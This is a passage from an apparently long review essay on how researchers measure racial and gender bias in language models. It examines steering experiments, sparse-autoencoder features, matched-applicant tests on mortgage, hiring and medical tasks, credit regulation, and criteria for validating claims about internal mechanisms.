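| Implicit prompts: "black" assigned to the negative word | 64.1% | 91.4% |

Alignment therefore reduced the bias the model openly endorsed and increased the bias in its word associations. Sun and colleagues suspected that the aligned model was treating "black" and "white" as colours. To test this in the smaller Llama 3 8B, they copied the activations for these words into a prompt that asked whether a hidden word refers to race or colour. Activations from the implicit prompts raised the likelihood of "colour" relative to "race" almost exactly as much as activations from prompts explicitly about colours did. Activations for names such as DeShawn and Jake had the opposite effect.

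They then replaced the activations for "black" and "white" with ones from the phrase "Race: black and white". The share of biased associations fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. Fine-tuning on 431 examples that treat the words as racial terms reduced it to 42.4%, slightly below the 50% expected if the words were assigned at random. Both interventions worked best in the early layers. The researchers hypothesise that safety training affects the model's answers only when the model represents the question as being about race.

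If "black" means a colour in these prompts, some of the associations may come from phrases such as "black mood" rather than beliefs about people. When racially indicative names replaced the colour words, the aligned model chose the biased association in only 38.5% of cases. Sun and colleagues count an association as biased whenever a reader could plausibly interpret it as racial. A reader who rejects that standard can still accept the experimental results, but would describe them as a misunderstanding of the question rather than hidden prejudice.

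The results don't contradict those of Bouchouchi and colleagues, because the two studies used different internal measures. Sun and colleagues measured whether the model represents race at all (a presence claim), while Bouchouchi and colleagues measured whether the model's representations of professions lie closer to one gender (an association claim). A model may need to represent race to avoid acting on racial associations. If so, removing race from the activations could make the output more biased.

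Strengthening the representation of race also had side effects that a bias score alone does not measure. Fine-tuning all the layers reduced explicit bias from 61.1% to 0.5%, but raised the share of unclear answers from 0.7% to 16.8%. Fine-tuning only the early layers reduced explicit bias less, to 11.5%, but raised the share of unclear answers to only 3.7%.

### Testing whether Gemma treats male as the default

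The forum experiment on Gemma-2-2B, which inferred a male default from labelled features, already combined several methods, but it relied on two names, on feature labels that might be wrong, and on few controls. A pipeline would need to improve on each of these:

| Stage | Experiment with Gemma-2-2B | What it would add |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Continue many sentences about "the person", "my friend" and people with various names | Whether the default extends beyond "John" and "Mary" |
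| Internal measure | Compare sentences about "a person" with ones about "a man" and "a woman" along a gender direction | Evidence for an association that doesn't depend on feature labels |
| Correlation | Check whether sentences that lie nearer to "man" also get more male continuations | Evidence that the two measures concern the same thing |
| Intervention | Move the activations along the gender direction and, as a control, equally far along other directions | Evidence that the model uses the representation |
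| Selectivity | Repeat the intervention with "actress", "actor" and stated pronouns | Whether the intervention changes the default or all handling of gender |

The measures would have to suit the claim. The polarisation score used by Bouchouchi and colleagues can't detect a male default, because a model that calls everyone "he" scores zero. The relevant number is the average bias μ, which they also calculate. Their internal score has the same limitation, because it is a standard deviation and doesn't change if every profession moves equally far towards "man".

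An internal test of a default also needs a neutral point, and zero on the gender direction may not be one. Suppose that sentences about a man have an average projection of 2, sentences about a woman 6, and sentences about "a person" 3. All three are positive, so by their sign alone they would all count as female. A better measure is

position = (2·person − man − woman) / (woman − man)

which is −1 if "a person" coincides with "a man", 1 if it coincides with "a woman", and 0 halfway between. In this example it is −0.5, so "a person" lies towards the male side.

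The same problem affects ablation. Removing the gender direction sets every projection to zero, which is −2 on this scale, twice as far to the male side as an ordinary sentence about a man. If Gemma then wrote "man" about everyone, the ablation itself could be the cause. Setting the projection to 4, the midpoint, would be a fairer test. If Gemma still wrote "man" for both John and Mary, the result would support a male default, unless "man" was just the more common word after "young". The same problem may affect the experiment on pictures, where ablation lowered the share of female answers for nurses, preschool teachers, librarians and pilots. The share could have fallen because ablation removed a female association or because it moved every picture towards "male".

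Some errors would survive all these stages. The forum author's German prompt, for example, ruled out "woman" grammatically. If a pipeline used that prompt throughout, the output would be male, the activations might reflect the masculine grammar, and the two measures could agree perfectly. Using identical prompts makes measurements comparable, but one badly chosen prompt can then distort all of them. Researchers can guard against this by calculating the gender direction from one set of sentences and testing it on sentences worded differently.

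The judge model that labels the texts can introduce another shared error. It might label a text about "a young lad" as neutral, much as a feature labeller can describe men as "people", and the pipeline would then underestimate the default. Bouchouchi and colleagues reduced this risk by instructing their judge to look for explicit signs of gender, and they checked a sample of its labels by hand. For short texts, a simple program that counts pronouns and gendered nouns would provide a second check that doesn't depend on a language model.

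Every stage also uses the same definition of bias, and measurements cannot settle whether a preference for "man" that matches the training text counts as a bias. Even strong evidence that Gemma defaults to male in sentences about young people would not show how it makes decisions about real people, such as whether to approve a mortgage.

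## Matched-applicant tests in lending, hiring and medicine

The most direct test of an outcome claim is to give a model the same application twice, changing only the part that signals the applicant's race or gender. Economists used this design to study employers, and researchers have since applied it to language models that assess mortgage applications, CVs and patients.

### Identical applications, different names

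Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, sent nearly 5,000 invented CVs in response to more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. They randomly gave half the CVs distinctively White names, such as Emily Walsh, and half distinctively African American names, such as Lakisha Washington. CVs with White names received one callback for about every 10 sent, and those with African American names received one for about every 15. A White name increased callbacks by as much as eight more years of experience did.

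Because the names are assigned to CVs at random, the two groups of CVs are equally good on average, so a difference in callbacks that is too large to be chance must come from the names. Employment records could not have shown this as clearly, because employers know things about applicants that the records leave out.

The names should signal race and as little else as possible. Bertrand and Mullainathan used Massachusetts birth records to find first names that were much more common in one group than the other, then asked 30 people in Chicago about each name. They dropped names such as Jerome, which was distinctively African American in the records but not perceived that way by many people. Because a name can also suggest social class, they compared callback rates with the education of mothers who had chosen each name. They found little relationship, but they still describe their result as,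 strictly speaking, an effect of how names sound.

Matched-applicant tests are easier to run on models than on employers. An employer would probably notice the same CV under two names, so researchers had to send each employer CVs that differed in more than the name. A researcher can give a model two versions of every application that differ only in the name, and count the pairs in which the decision changes. The result applies only to the kinds of applications, names and prompts tested.

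### Equal decisions on mortgage applications

In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) combined a matched-applicant test with steering. They created 1,500 pairs of invented American mortgage applications, each with a name, a credit score band, an income, a loan amount, the loan's share of the property's value, and a county. The two applications in a pair differed only in the name, which came from a list of 15 associated with White Americans or a list of 15 associated with Black Americans. The researchers gave the applications to Gemma-3-12B, an open Google model from 2025, told it to answer "A" to approve or "B" to deny, and blocked all other answers.

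The model approved 409 of the 1,500 applications with White names (27.27%) and 407 of the 1,500 with Black names (27.13%). The name changed the decision in 22 pairs. In 12 of them the model approved only the applicant with the White name, and in the other 10 it approved only the applicant with the Black name. A difference this small could easily be chance (p = 0.83). A rough 95% confidence interval calculated from these counts runs from 0.5 percentage points in favour of Black names to 0.7 in favour of White names, so the test rules out all but a small gap on applications like these.

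Equal approval rates could hide a bias if most applications were easy to decide. But Tripathy and Buckmann also compared the score for "A" minus the score for "B", which can shift even when the decision stays the same. They found no significant difference in this margin either, after allowing for credit score and the other details.

### The difference between the groups inside the model

Tripathy and Buckmann then examined the activation at the last token of each prompt. At every layer, they subtracted the White-name activation from the Black-name activation in each pair and averaged the differences. The length of this average difference, μ, rose from about 0 in the first layer to about 1,200 near the end of the network, then fell to about 8 in the final layer. They conclude that the model amplifies a racial signal and suppresses it just before answering.

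The lengths alone don't show this, because activations themselves usually get larger from layer to layer. By the researchers' figures, μ was about 1% of the size of an activation both at layer 24, where it began to grow, and at layer 46, where it peaked. The fall in the final layer may just be due to rescaling. Models like this one rescale the activation before computing the answer, and the software library the researchers used normally reports the last layer after that step. Despite this fall, the activations of paired applications pointed in slightly less similar directions in the final layer than before it.

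The study gives better evidence for a presence claim. When the researchers paired names from the same racial group, the average difference was much smaller, even relative to the size of the activations. This suggests the model distinguishes the two groups of names. However, if the researchers drew both names in each pair at random from one list, the differences would largely cancel out in the average, whether or not the model represented race. Dividing the 30 names into two fixed, racially mixed groups would be a fairer comparison.

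### Steering approvals into denials

For the steering experiment, Tripathy and Buckmann used 100 of the pairs. The model had approved 32 of the applicants with White names and 31 of those with Black names. They added μ, multiplied by a factor of 5 to 40, to the activations for the 32 approved White-name applications, one layer at a time. In layers 18 to 24, a factor of 40 turned nearly all the approvals into denials. They infer that the model has a latent bias, meaning that it retains racial information that could change its decisions but has learned not to use it.

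These steering strengths are far outside the normal range. Replacing a White name with a Black one moves the activation by μ on average. The weakest steering moved it by 5μ and the strongest by 40μ, or about 40% of the activation's own size at layer 24. The matched-applicant test is in effect the same experiment at a strength of 1. In that test, changing the name turned only 12 of 409 approvals into denials, and it turned 10 denials into approvals.

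At such high strengths, steering might produce denials just by disrupting the model, which denies 73% of applicants anyway. The researchers ran four versions of the experiment, which can partly separate this explanation from theirs:

| Applications steered | Steered towards | Prediction if a "Black" signal counts against applicants | Prediction if strong steering causes denials | Reported result |
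|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved, White name | Black | Denied | Denied | Nearly all denied |
| Approved, Black name | White | Still approved | Denied | Not clearly reported |
| Denied, White name | Black | Still denied | Still denied | Little change |
| Denied, Black name | White | Approved | Still denied | Little change |

The two explanations differ only in the second and fourth rows. The fourth row's result fits disruption better, although the denied applicants may have been too far from approval for any steering to change the decision. The second row would be more informative, but the study's text describes a test on denied applicants, while its design lists approved ones. According to the abstract, steering in the reverse direction had minimal effects. If that includes the second row, strong steering does not always cause denials, and the direction matters. Even then, the direction need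 not be about race, because any vector that lowers the score of "A" when added will tend to raise it when subtracted.

As a placebo, Tripathy and Buckmann steered with the average differences from the same-race pairs, which turned far fewer approvals into denials. But those vectors were much shorter than μ, and the researchers do not report lengthening them to match or trying a random vector of the same length as μ. Without a control of that length, the test can't show whether the denials came from racial content or from the size of the change.

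The vector's length also complicates a further experiment, in which they took μ from late layers and added it at layer 24. With the vector from layer 46, a strength of 10 was enough to turn every approval into a denial. They conclude that the late layers contain a stronger version of the same signal. However, their formula does not rescale the vector. If μ had a length of 100 at layer 24 (an invented figure) and 1,200 at layer 46, then adding the layer 46 vector at strength 10 would make a change three times as large as adding the layer 24 vector at strength 40.

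### Other models and the search for a race feature

Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B also treated the matched applicants alike, and the average difference between the groups also grew across their layers. In Qwen, however, steering worked best on applications with Black names, the opposite of Gemma, and in later layers. If these asymmetries measure latent bias, the two models have opposite biases that both happen not to affect their decisions. It is at least as plausible that μ overlaps with the approval decision differently in each model.

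In Llama, steering did not reliably change decisions. At the layers where it had an effect, the combined probability of "A" and "B" fell below 50%, so without restrictions on its output the model would often have written something other than a decision. The researchers attribute this to the model's smaller size. The result also shows that steering in this task can be strong enough to make a model incoherent, which is the main concern about the Gemma result.

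Two other studies give reasons not to treat the strength of a steering effect as a measure of bias. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that steering works better when the individual activation differences averaged to make the vector point in similar directions. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) found that it works better when the two sets of activations are clearly separated. A larger effect in one model than in another may therefore mean that the researchers obtained a cleaner vector, not that the model relies more on race.

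Tripathy and Buckmann also searched for features representing race in SAEs at four of Gemma's layers. They ranked the features by how much each one's activity varied with the race associated with the name, holding the loan details constant, and found none with an evident racial meaning. They suggest that race is spread over many features or that the SAEs, with about 16,000 features each, were too small. A difference of about 1% of the activation could also be lost in an SAE's reconstruction error.

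The researchers also used specially designed prompts and a little further training to make the model treat the two groups differently. Any model that can tell the names apart might learn to do this.

The claim that steering can change a model's decisions is therefore much weaker than the claim that the model has a latent bias. Adding enough of a direction for low credit scores would presumably produce denials too, and a direction for legal jargon might as well. The experiment shows that later layers respond to μ at high strengths, but not that the model associates Black applicants with a greater risk of default, or that this association would affect any ordinary application. Tripathy and Buckmann propose that regulators could require developers to show that adding such vectors doesn't systematically change decisions. An unbiased model could fail that test unless the test included control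 vectors of the same length and a sensible limit on strength.

### Hiring tests with realistic details

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) reports a bias in models' interview decisions that simpler tests had missed. Karvonen and Marks gave models real CVs from people in information technology, changed the names and pronouns, and asked whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate. In the simplest version, the four open models selected Black and White candidates for interviews at rates within about 2 percentage points of each other.

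The researchers then added realistic details, such as the company's name and a description of its culture from its careers page. In Mistral Small 24B, the gap between Black and White candidates grew from 2 points to 11. Gaps of 6 to 9 points appeared in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all since superseded. The gaps reached 12 points in some tests and consistently favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men.

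Small changes to the prompt had unpredictable effects. Asking the three commercial models to give their reasoning first removed the racial gap, but an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back. Deleting the passages about diversity from one company's description made little difference. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet made different decisions about 63 CVs depending on the name and pronouns, and its reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

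Gemma-3-12B, one of the four open models, had treated matched mortgage applicants alike, but it favoured Black candidates in the hiring test. If a "Black" signal in this model generally counted against applicants, one would expect the opposite. The studies don't contradict each other, because the tasks are different, but neither the steering result nor the equal mortgage decisions would have been a good guide to the model's bias in hiring.

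### Removing race and gender from hiring decisions

Karvonen and Marks then changed the activations of the open models with a method called affine concept editing. They calculated directions for race and gender from a separate set of artificial texts, using the difference in average activations between groups and adjusting for how much each coordinate normally varies. For a direction u of length one, the edit changes an activation v to

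v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

where b is halfway between the two groups' average positions along u. After the edit, every activation has the position b. In preliminary tests, setting it to zero instead, as ordinary ablation does, left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers.

Applying the edit at every token and layer reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below 1. The table shows what else changed. The interview rate is the average over all candidates in the realistic tests, and MMLU is the set of academic questions that Anthropic also used to check its steering.

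| Model | Interview rate before | Interview rate after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 39.7% | 32.9% | 79.9% | 79.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 79.6% | 79.3% | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 83.1% | 86.7% | 77.3% | 76.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 53.5% | 67.0% | 73.2% | 69.5% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in interview rates mainly to the correction of the bias, but that can't fully explain the change in Gemma 3 12B. Raising one group's rate by 12 points to match the other's would raise the average by only 6 points, and this model's average rose by 13.5. The edit apparently raised the interview rate for both groups. In the simple tests, where there was little bias to correct, no model's interview rate changed by more than 1.8 points.

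Even so, this is stronger evidence for a use claim than the mortgage steering, because the bias was present in the models' ordinary decisions and the edit reduced it by removing information rather than adding a large amount. Repeating the edit with unrelated directions would show how much of the improvement depends specifically on race and gender.

The researchers also tested a less explicit signal of race by replacing the identifying details in the CVs with membership of a university's alumni network. The models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, over those from Georgetown and Emory, which are predominantly White. The same edit greatly reduced this gap, although its race direction came from texts that signalled race in other ways. Bertrand and Mullainathan had avoided group affiliations because these may convey more than race. Karvonen and Marks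 accept that a university may also signal prestige or region, but the edit's success suggests that race was part of the reason for the gap.

The researchers didn't aim to erase all concepts of race and gender. But they did not test how well the edited models still handled words such as "actress", so the results don't support the claim that the edits were selective.

In an exploratory analysis, the researchers also tried to predict which models would become biased. They estimated how much each SAE feature affected the hiring decision. Models with more race or gender features among the most influential seemed to show more bias later, in the realistic tests. But the researchers had few models and many ways to analyse the data, and a similar attempt to predict which anti-bias instructions would fail gave inconsistent results, so they drew no firm conclusion. If such predictions were reliable,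 they would be a good reason to examine the internals of models that pass a simple test.

### Race features in models that read medical notes

Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, found SAE features related to race. They studied Gemma 2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, using hospital discharge summaries from patients who identified as Black or White. For each summary, they recorded each feature's highest activation on any token, then trained a probe to predict the patient's race from these values. The most predictive feature in each model was labeled as relating to African American ethnicity. On its own, it distinguished Black from White patients with an AUC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger one, although only 4.3% of the summaries mentioned race.

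Tripathy and Buckmann may have found no such feature because the only clue to race in their applications was a name, whereas some medical notes state race outright.

In the smaller model, the feature was active on "Black" and "African-American" and on conditions that are relatively common among Black patients, such as high blood pressure in pregnancy. It was also active on mentions of cocaine, prison and gunshot wounds, which the researchers call problematic associations. A feature that combines a racial identity with crime is evidence of an association between the two in the model.

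Both models were asked whether a patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. Steering with the feature raised the share of "yes" answers by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Steering with features for White identity changed it by −1 and 9 points. This is a better control than the placebo in the mortgage study because it also changed the race the model gave for the patient, in 80% to 100% of the outputs.

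The steering has two weaknesses. The feature responds to violence and prison, so adding it may directly suggest a violent patient, without the model inferring anything from race. The researchers also chose the strength on a separate sample by dividing the share of "yes" answers by the perplexity of the text. This favours strengths that produce the answer they were looking for, so the size of the effect is weak evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary use.

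Ahsan and Wallace also compared cases that differed only in the patient's stated race. The effects here were statistically significant but much smaller. Three tasks asked whether a patient was at risk of a condition, and the fourth asked whether to give pain medication. The table shows how much higher the log-odds of "yes" were for a Black patient.

| Task | Model | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
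| Cocaine abuse | 2B | 0.15 |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy | 2B | 0.18 |
| Uterine fibroids | 9B | 0.51 |
| Pain medication | 2B | 0.17 |
| Pain medication | 9B | −0.20 |

For a patient with a 50% chance of "yes", a log-odds increase of 0.15 would raise that chance to about 54%, and an increase of 0.51 would raise it to about 62%. On pain medication, the smaller model favoured Black patients and the larger one favoured White patients, a reversal no one could have predicted from a steering experiment on belligerence.

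Ablating the race feature worked well in a simple writing task. When asked to invent a patient with a cocaine problem, the smaller model made the patient Black 88% of the time. Ablation reduced this to 46%, while an instruction to avoid stereotypes reduced it to 64%. On the more realistic tasks in the table, ablating seven to nine race features changed the gap between "yes" and "no" by less than 3%. It had no effect on the racial difference in three of the five cases and reduced it by 0.05 for fibroids and 0.03 for high blood pressure. An instruction not to make assumptions based on race reduced the difference in four cases but overcorrected on cocaine abuse.

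An internal edit worked in hiring after instructions had failed, but in medicine instructions did better than an internal edit. The edits were very different. Karvonen and Marks calculated their directions from labelled groups and changed every layer, whereas Ahsan and Wallace removed a few SAE features from a single layer and found that ablating features in five layers didn't help either. They suggest that in realistic notes, race may be spread out and entangled with medical concepts. If so, removing more of it could also remove information that a doctor needs.

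### What regulators ask for

American credit rules focus on how lenders treat applicants, not on what their models represent internally. Under the *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B*, treating applicants differently because of race or sex is illegal even if the lender doesn't consciously intend to discriminate. Its examples compare similarly situated applicants, as a matched-applicant test does. It also bars credit scoring systems from using any protected characteristic except age as a variable. According to the bureau's examination procedures, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)* (2026), the regulation doesn't require any particular method of credit analysis. Lenders must give rejected applicants the specific principal reason or tell them how to obtain it. Internal evidence might help to identify that reason, but the procedures specify only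 what the notice must contain, not how to examine a model. In April 2026 the bureau removed the "effects test", under which a neutral practice could be unlawful because of its unequal results. Berry (2026) reported a similar retreat by the Federal Trade Commission in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*. Two organisations have challenged the bureau's changes in court, as Rouzer (2026) announced in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. Some states keep stricter rules.

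Tripathy and Buckmann cite two European documents. Article 10 of the EU's AI Act calls for measures to detect, prevent and mitigate bias, and a 2022 British discussion paper calls for fairness and explainability in financial services. They argue that testing outputs alone can't meet these aims, but the passages they cite don't mention activations or require any internal test. These documents cover credit, financial services and AI systems in general, so they don't establish what evidence employment regulators would accept or require.

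## Criteria for judging claims about internal mechanisms

The lending rules and AI laws discussed above set no standard for evidence from inside a model, but researchers have proposed several. Some come from measurement theory, which social scientists developed to check whether a number measures what its name suggests. Others come from neuroscience and the study of causation.

### Measuring what nobody can observe directly

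*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applies measurement theory to software that makes decisions about people. Nobody can observe a person's socioeconomic status directly, so researchers infer it from things like income. Measurement theorists call such a property a construct. Gender bias in a language model is also a construct, which researchers infer from pronoun probabilities or from positions along a direction in the model's internal representations.

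A measure is reliable if it gives similar results when the construct hasn't changed. Jacobs and Wallach describe an experienced New York teacher who scored 6 out of 100 on an official measure of effectiveness one year and 96 the next. A bias score would be similarly unreliable if it fell from high to negligible when a researcher replaced "My friend is a nurse" with "A friend of mine is a nurse". Reliability is not enough, because a "bias score" that actually measured how common each job title is would also give repeatable results.

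Convergent validity means that a measure agrees with other measures of the same construct. If position along a gender direction measures stereotypes, it should correlate with people's ratings of how stereotyped each job is. Bolukbasi and colleagues found a moderate correlation. Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement with a poorly validated measure can be misleading. Two formulas that use arrests as a record of crime will tend to rate the same defendants as risky, whatever errors the arrest data contain. Similarly, two bias scores can agree because they use the same badly worded prompts.

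Discriminant validity means that a measure doesn't accidentally pick up other constructs. American healthcare providers used formulas that selected patients for extra care by predicted cost, as a proxy for medical need. In one case, only 18% of the selected patients were Black, fewer than expected from their health, because cost also reflects access to care. A gender-bias score would fail in a similar way if it rose with a job's prestige. *The Proxy Presumption*, a 2026 paper on measuring social concepts from text, includes a stricter test called incremental validity. To apply this test to a gender direction, a researcher would first predict people's stereotype ratings from nuisance variables, such as each job title's frequency and topic, then check whether adding the direction improves the prediction.

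A measure has predictive validity if it is related to things that the construct should affect and that weren't used to build the measure. For example, a bias score from short prompts should predict how differently the model describes women and men in job references. The surname associations that Abdullah X found in Gemini 3.6 Flash failed this kind of test because they didn't carry over to the model's scores for applicants.

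Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree and separate disagreements about measurement from disagreements about values. Better measurement can't settle whether a preference for "she" that matches employment statistics counts as a bias, because that is a question of values. Wallach and others have since divided measurement into four parts, which *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025) summarises: a broad concept, an explicit definition, an instrument such as a set of prompts with a formula, and the scores it produces. Studies of bias inside networks often move from the concept to the instrument without an explicit definition.

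Directions inside a model need one more test, because researchers can change them. *Same Outcome, Different Readout* (2026), which studies a direction for how good or bad an outcome is, calls this test causal validity. It requires that the model's behaviour depend on the direction, not just that steering along it has an effect. In the mortgage experiment, very large additions turned approvals into denials, which shows only that steering had an effect.

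### Necessity, sufficiency, specificity and robustness

A component is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour fails without it, and sufficient if it can produce the behaviour without the other components. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) builds formal tests on similar ideas. A circuit should perform the behaviour as well as the whole model does, and the model should lose the behaviour when researchers remove the circuit.

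A study needs to test both whether a component is necessary for a biased output and whether it is sufficient. In one hypothetical model, either of two attention heads is sufficient to produce "she" after "nurse". Ablating one head changes nothing because the other takes over, so a researcher who ablates only one head at a time will miss both. In a second hypothetical model, producing "she" requires both heads. Ablating either one removes the stereotype, so each is necessary, but restoring one alone doesn't bring it back, so neither is sufficient.

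A selectivity claim asserts specificity, meaning that the component serves the behaviour being studied and not others. Mechanistic Validity's *The Neuroscience Lens* gives a bottleneck as an example of a component that lacks specificity. Many computations pass through it, so it is necessary for all of them, but it does not carry out any particular one.

Researchers also need to rule out general damage to the model. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) measured how often an intervention produced the intended change and how coherent the text remained. The study covered sparse autoencoders, probes and two methods that translate activations into likely next words, on four models with up to 8 billion parameters. The interventions often made the text less coherent, and simple prompting did better.

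A robust result holds under changes that shouldn't matter, such as rewording the prompts or retraining an SAE with another random seed. *Certified Circuits* (2026) criticises existing search methods because the circuit they find depends strongly on the chosen examples. It proposes repeating the search on random subsets of the data. For gender bias, this would show whether the result depended on a few professions or sentence templates.

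Even a result that passes these tests depends on assumptions. Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Position* that "validation is not identification", meaning that a measured effect doesn't by itself show which mechanism produced it. Activation patching, for example, assumes that the chosen components include every route by which the information travels, that the patch doesn't activate a normally inactive route, and that the output measure captures the property of interest. Lin and Liu want authors to list such assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if that assumption were false.

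One audit of ten well-known papers found that none had a section on the assumptions their causal claims need. Eight relied wholly or partly on a validation score instead. The sample was small and hand-picked, and one person coded it. A second audit of 30 papers also found no such sections, but its two coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they could hardly have seen one. The argument for stating assumptions doesn't depend on these counts, because a causal claim needs them however many papers leave them out.

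Joshi and colleagues, who make a similar complaint about causal language, had language models compare the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers with the strength of the methods behind them. Of 43 claims checked against the original papers, 84% needed no correction.

### The mechanistic-validity framework

Mechanistic Validity, a website last updated in May 2026, groups about 27 such criteria under five headings, which it calls lenses. One of its case studies assesses the claim that gender bias is located in identifiable parts of a model and that researchers can remove it cleanly. The case study rates this claim "weak" overall on every lens.

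| Lens | Question | Main reason for the weak rating |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | Is the thing claimed a coherent concept? | Bias can't be separated from knowledge of gender |
| Internal | Does the component carry out the computation? | Interventions remove gender information in general |
| External | Does the result hold elsewhere, without side effects? | Debiasing often fails on other benchmarks and damages knowledge |
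| Measurement | Is the instrument trustworthy? | Different bias benchmarks disagree |
| Interpretive | Does the wording match the evidence? | "We removed gender bias" often means a lower score on one benchmark |

The case study concludes that the construct itself is incoherent, so that no amount of further evidence could establish the claim.

The site names no author or institution, so its framework should be treated as one proposal and judged only on its arguments. Its pages also conflict. Mechanistic Validity's *The Five Validity Types* states that no published paper has reached the highest rating, but the site's *Case Studies* page gives that rating to two results, qualified as "within scope". Most of the criteria also appear in published work, so they don't depend on the site. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, for example, also covers whether components are necessary, sufficient and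 specific. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, a 2025 conference paper, instead sets out formal axioms that require an explanation to match the network approximately at each step, so that the steps still match when combined.

The ratings for specificity and wording are fair. Few studies in this field test gender knowledge after removing a bias, and several describe a lower score as the removal of bias. The verdict of incoherence is harder to defend.

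First, the case study treats three different claims as one: a direction in word embeddings, attention heads in GPT-2, and the many directions that INLP removes. It counts the different locations they give for bias as a failure of convergence. But word embeddings have no attention heads, so these methods could not have found bias in the same place. *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias* (2023) makes a fairer comparison by applying three search methods to the 144 attention heads of one model, GPT-2 small, and reports significant overlap between the components they selected.

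The evidence on separability is also incomplete. The site's table of side effects has a question mark for the effect of head ablation on gender knowledge. The case study nevertheless states, without giving measurements, that no strength of intervention reduces bias without a loss of knowledge. Shan and Mueller's results are partial evidence against this claim, since in one format an ablation weakened a race stereotype with little loss of name recognition.

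Finally, two behaviours can share a mechanism and still be distinct. Stammering and fluent speech use the same vocal cords, but clinicians can still measure and treat stammering as a distinct condition. Similarly, researchers can define a stereotype by what a model does after "nurse" and gender knowledge by what it does after "actress", and measure each without knowing whether the same attention heads are involved in both. If they are, it is wrong to call those heads "the bias circuit", but this doesn't undermine the concept of gender bias.

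### Several explanations for one network

Several different findings can also pass the same tests. Suppose that three attention heads each add one point to the score for "she" after "nurse", and the model writes "she" if the total is at least two. Any two heads are enough to reproduce the behaviour. One researcher could report that the bias lies in heads 1 and 2, and another that it lies in heads 2 and 3, each with a perfect test result. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't help, because all three possible pairs are the same size.

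Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for multiple explanations of the same behavior in networks small enough to check exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits in it that reproduced its answers perfectly. Each circuit could be explained as a series of logical steps in an average of 535.8 consistent ways, for a total of about 45,500 explanations.

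Suppose a neuron's value is 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when only one input is 1, and 1 when both are. A researcher who counts any value above 0.25 as "on" will conclude that the neuron detects whether at least one input is 1, while one who uses a cut-off of 0.75 will conclude that it detects whether both are. Both descriptions fit every input, and a network could use either operation as a step in computing XOR.

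The researchers also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for parts of the network that behaved like the algorithms' steps under intervention. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to four tasks.

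Some of these explanations may differ only trivially, such as by an extra connection that has no effect. The networks were also tiny compared with a language model. Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a somewhat larger network, which distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. They acknowledge they have not shown the same for language models.

If the goal is to predict or control a model, two explanations that do so equally well may both be acceptable. A company that wants fewer stereotyped answers may not care whether it changes attention heads 1 and 2 or heads 2 and 3. Someone who wants to know where the bias is needs stricter criteria, such as a causal reason for excluding each other component, or agreement between several kinds of test. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) compares models without first settling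 on a single explanation for each. It also helps to report "a circuit" found by a named procedure instead of "the circuit", as Mechanistic Validity's *The Mechanistic Interpretability Lens* recommends.

### Matching any algorithm to any network

The second limit concerns methods such as distributed alignment search, which Trinley and colleagues used to study pronouns. These methods use a mapping between the variables of a proposed algorithm and the network's activations. The researcher changes a variable, uses the mapping to find the corresponding activation, and patches it into the network. The score is the share of the network's answers after patching that match the algorithm's, so it depends on the mapping.

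Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the mapping between a network and an algorithm can be arbitrarily complex, almost any algorithm can achieve a perfect score on almost any network. The main conditions are that different inputs produce different activations and that the later layers can produce every possible answer.

In the following invented example, a model writes "she" when one activation is negative and "he" when it is positive.

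| Word in the prompt | First letter | Activation | Model writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | n | −1.3 | she |
| secretary | s | −0.4 | she |
| electrician | e | 0.6 | he |
| butcher | b | 2.1 | he |

A researcher could appear to confirm the absurd hypothesis that a model identifies a job's first letter and writes "he" for letters in the first half of the alphabet. She uses a table that lists an activation for each letter as the mapping. To replace the n of "nurse" with b, she looks up the activation for b, which is 2.1, and inserts it. The model writes "he", as predicted. Every other swap works too, so the hypothesis scores 100% even if the network represents nothing about spelling, because the mapping supplies the letters.

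Sutter and colleagues showed that flexible mappings can appear to find an algorithm for a task in language models that can't do the task. Their task was to complete sentences about Mary and John with the right name. The mappings reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy in randomly initialised models, which had learned nothing, and also worked on the smallest trained Pythia models.

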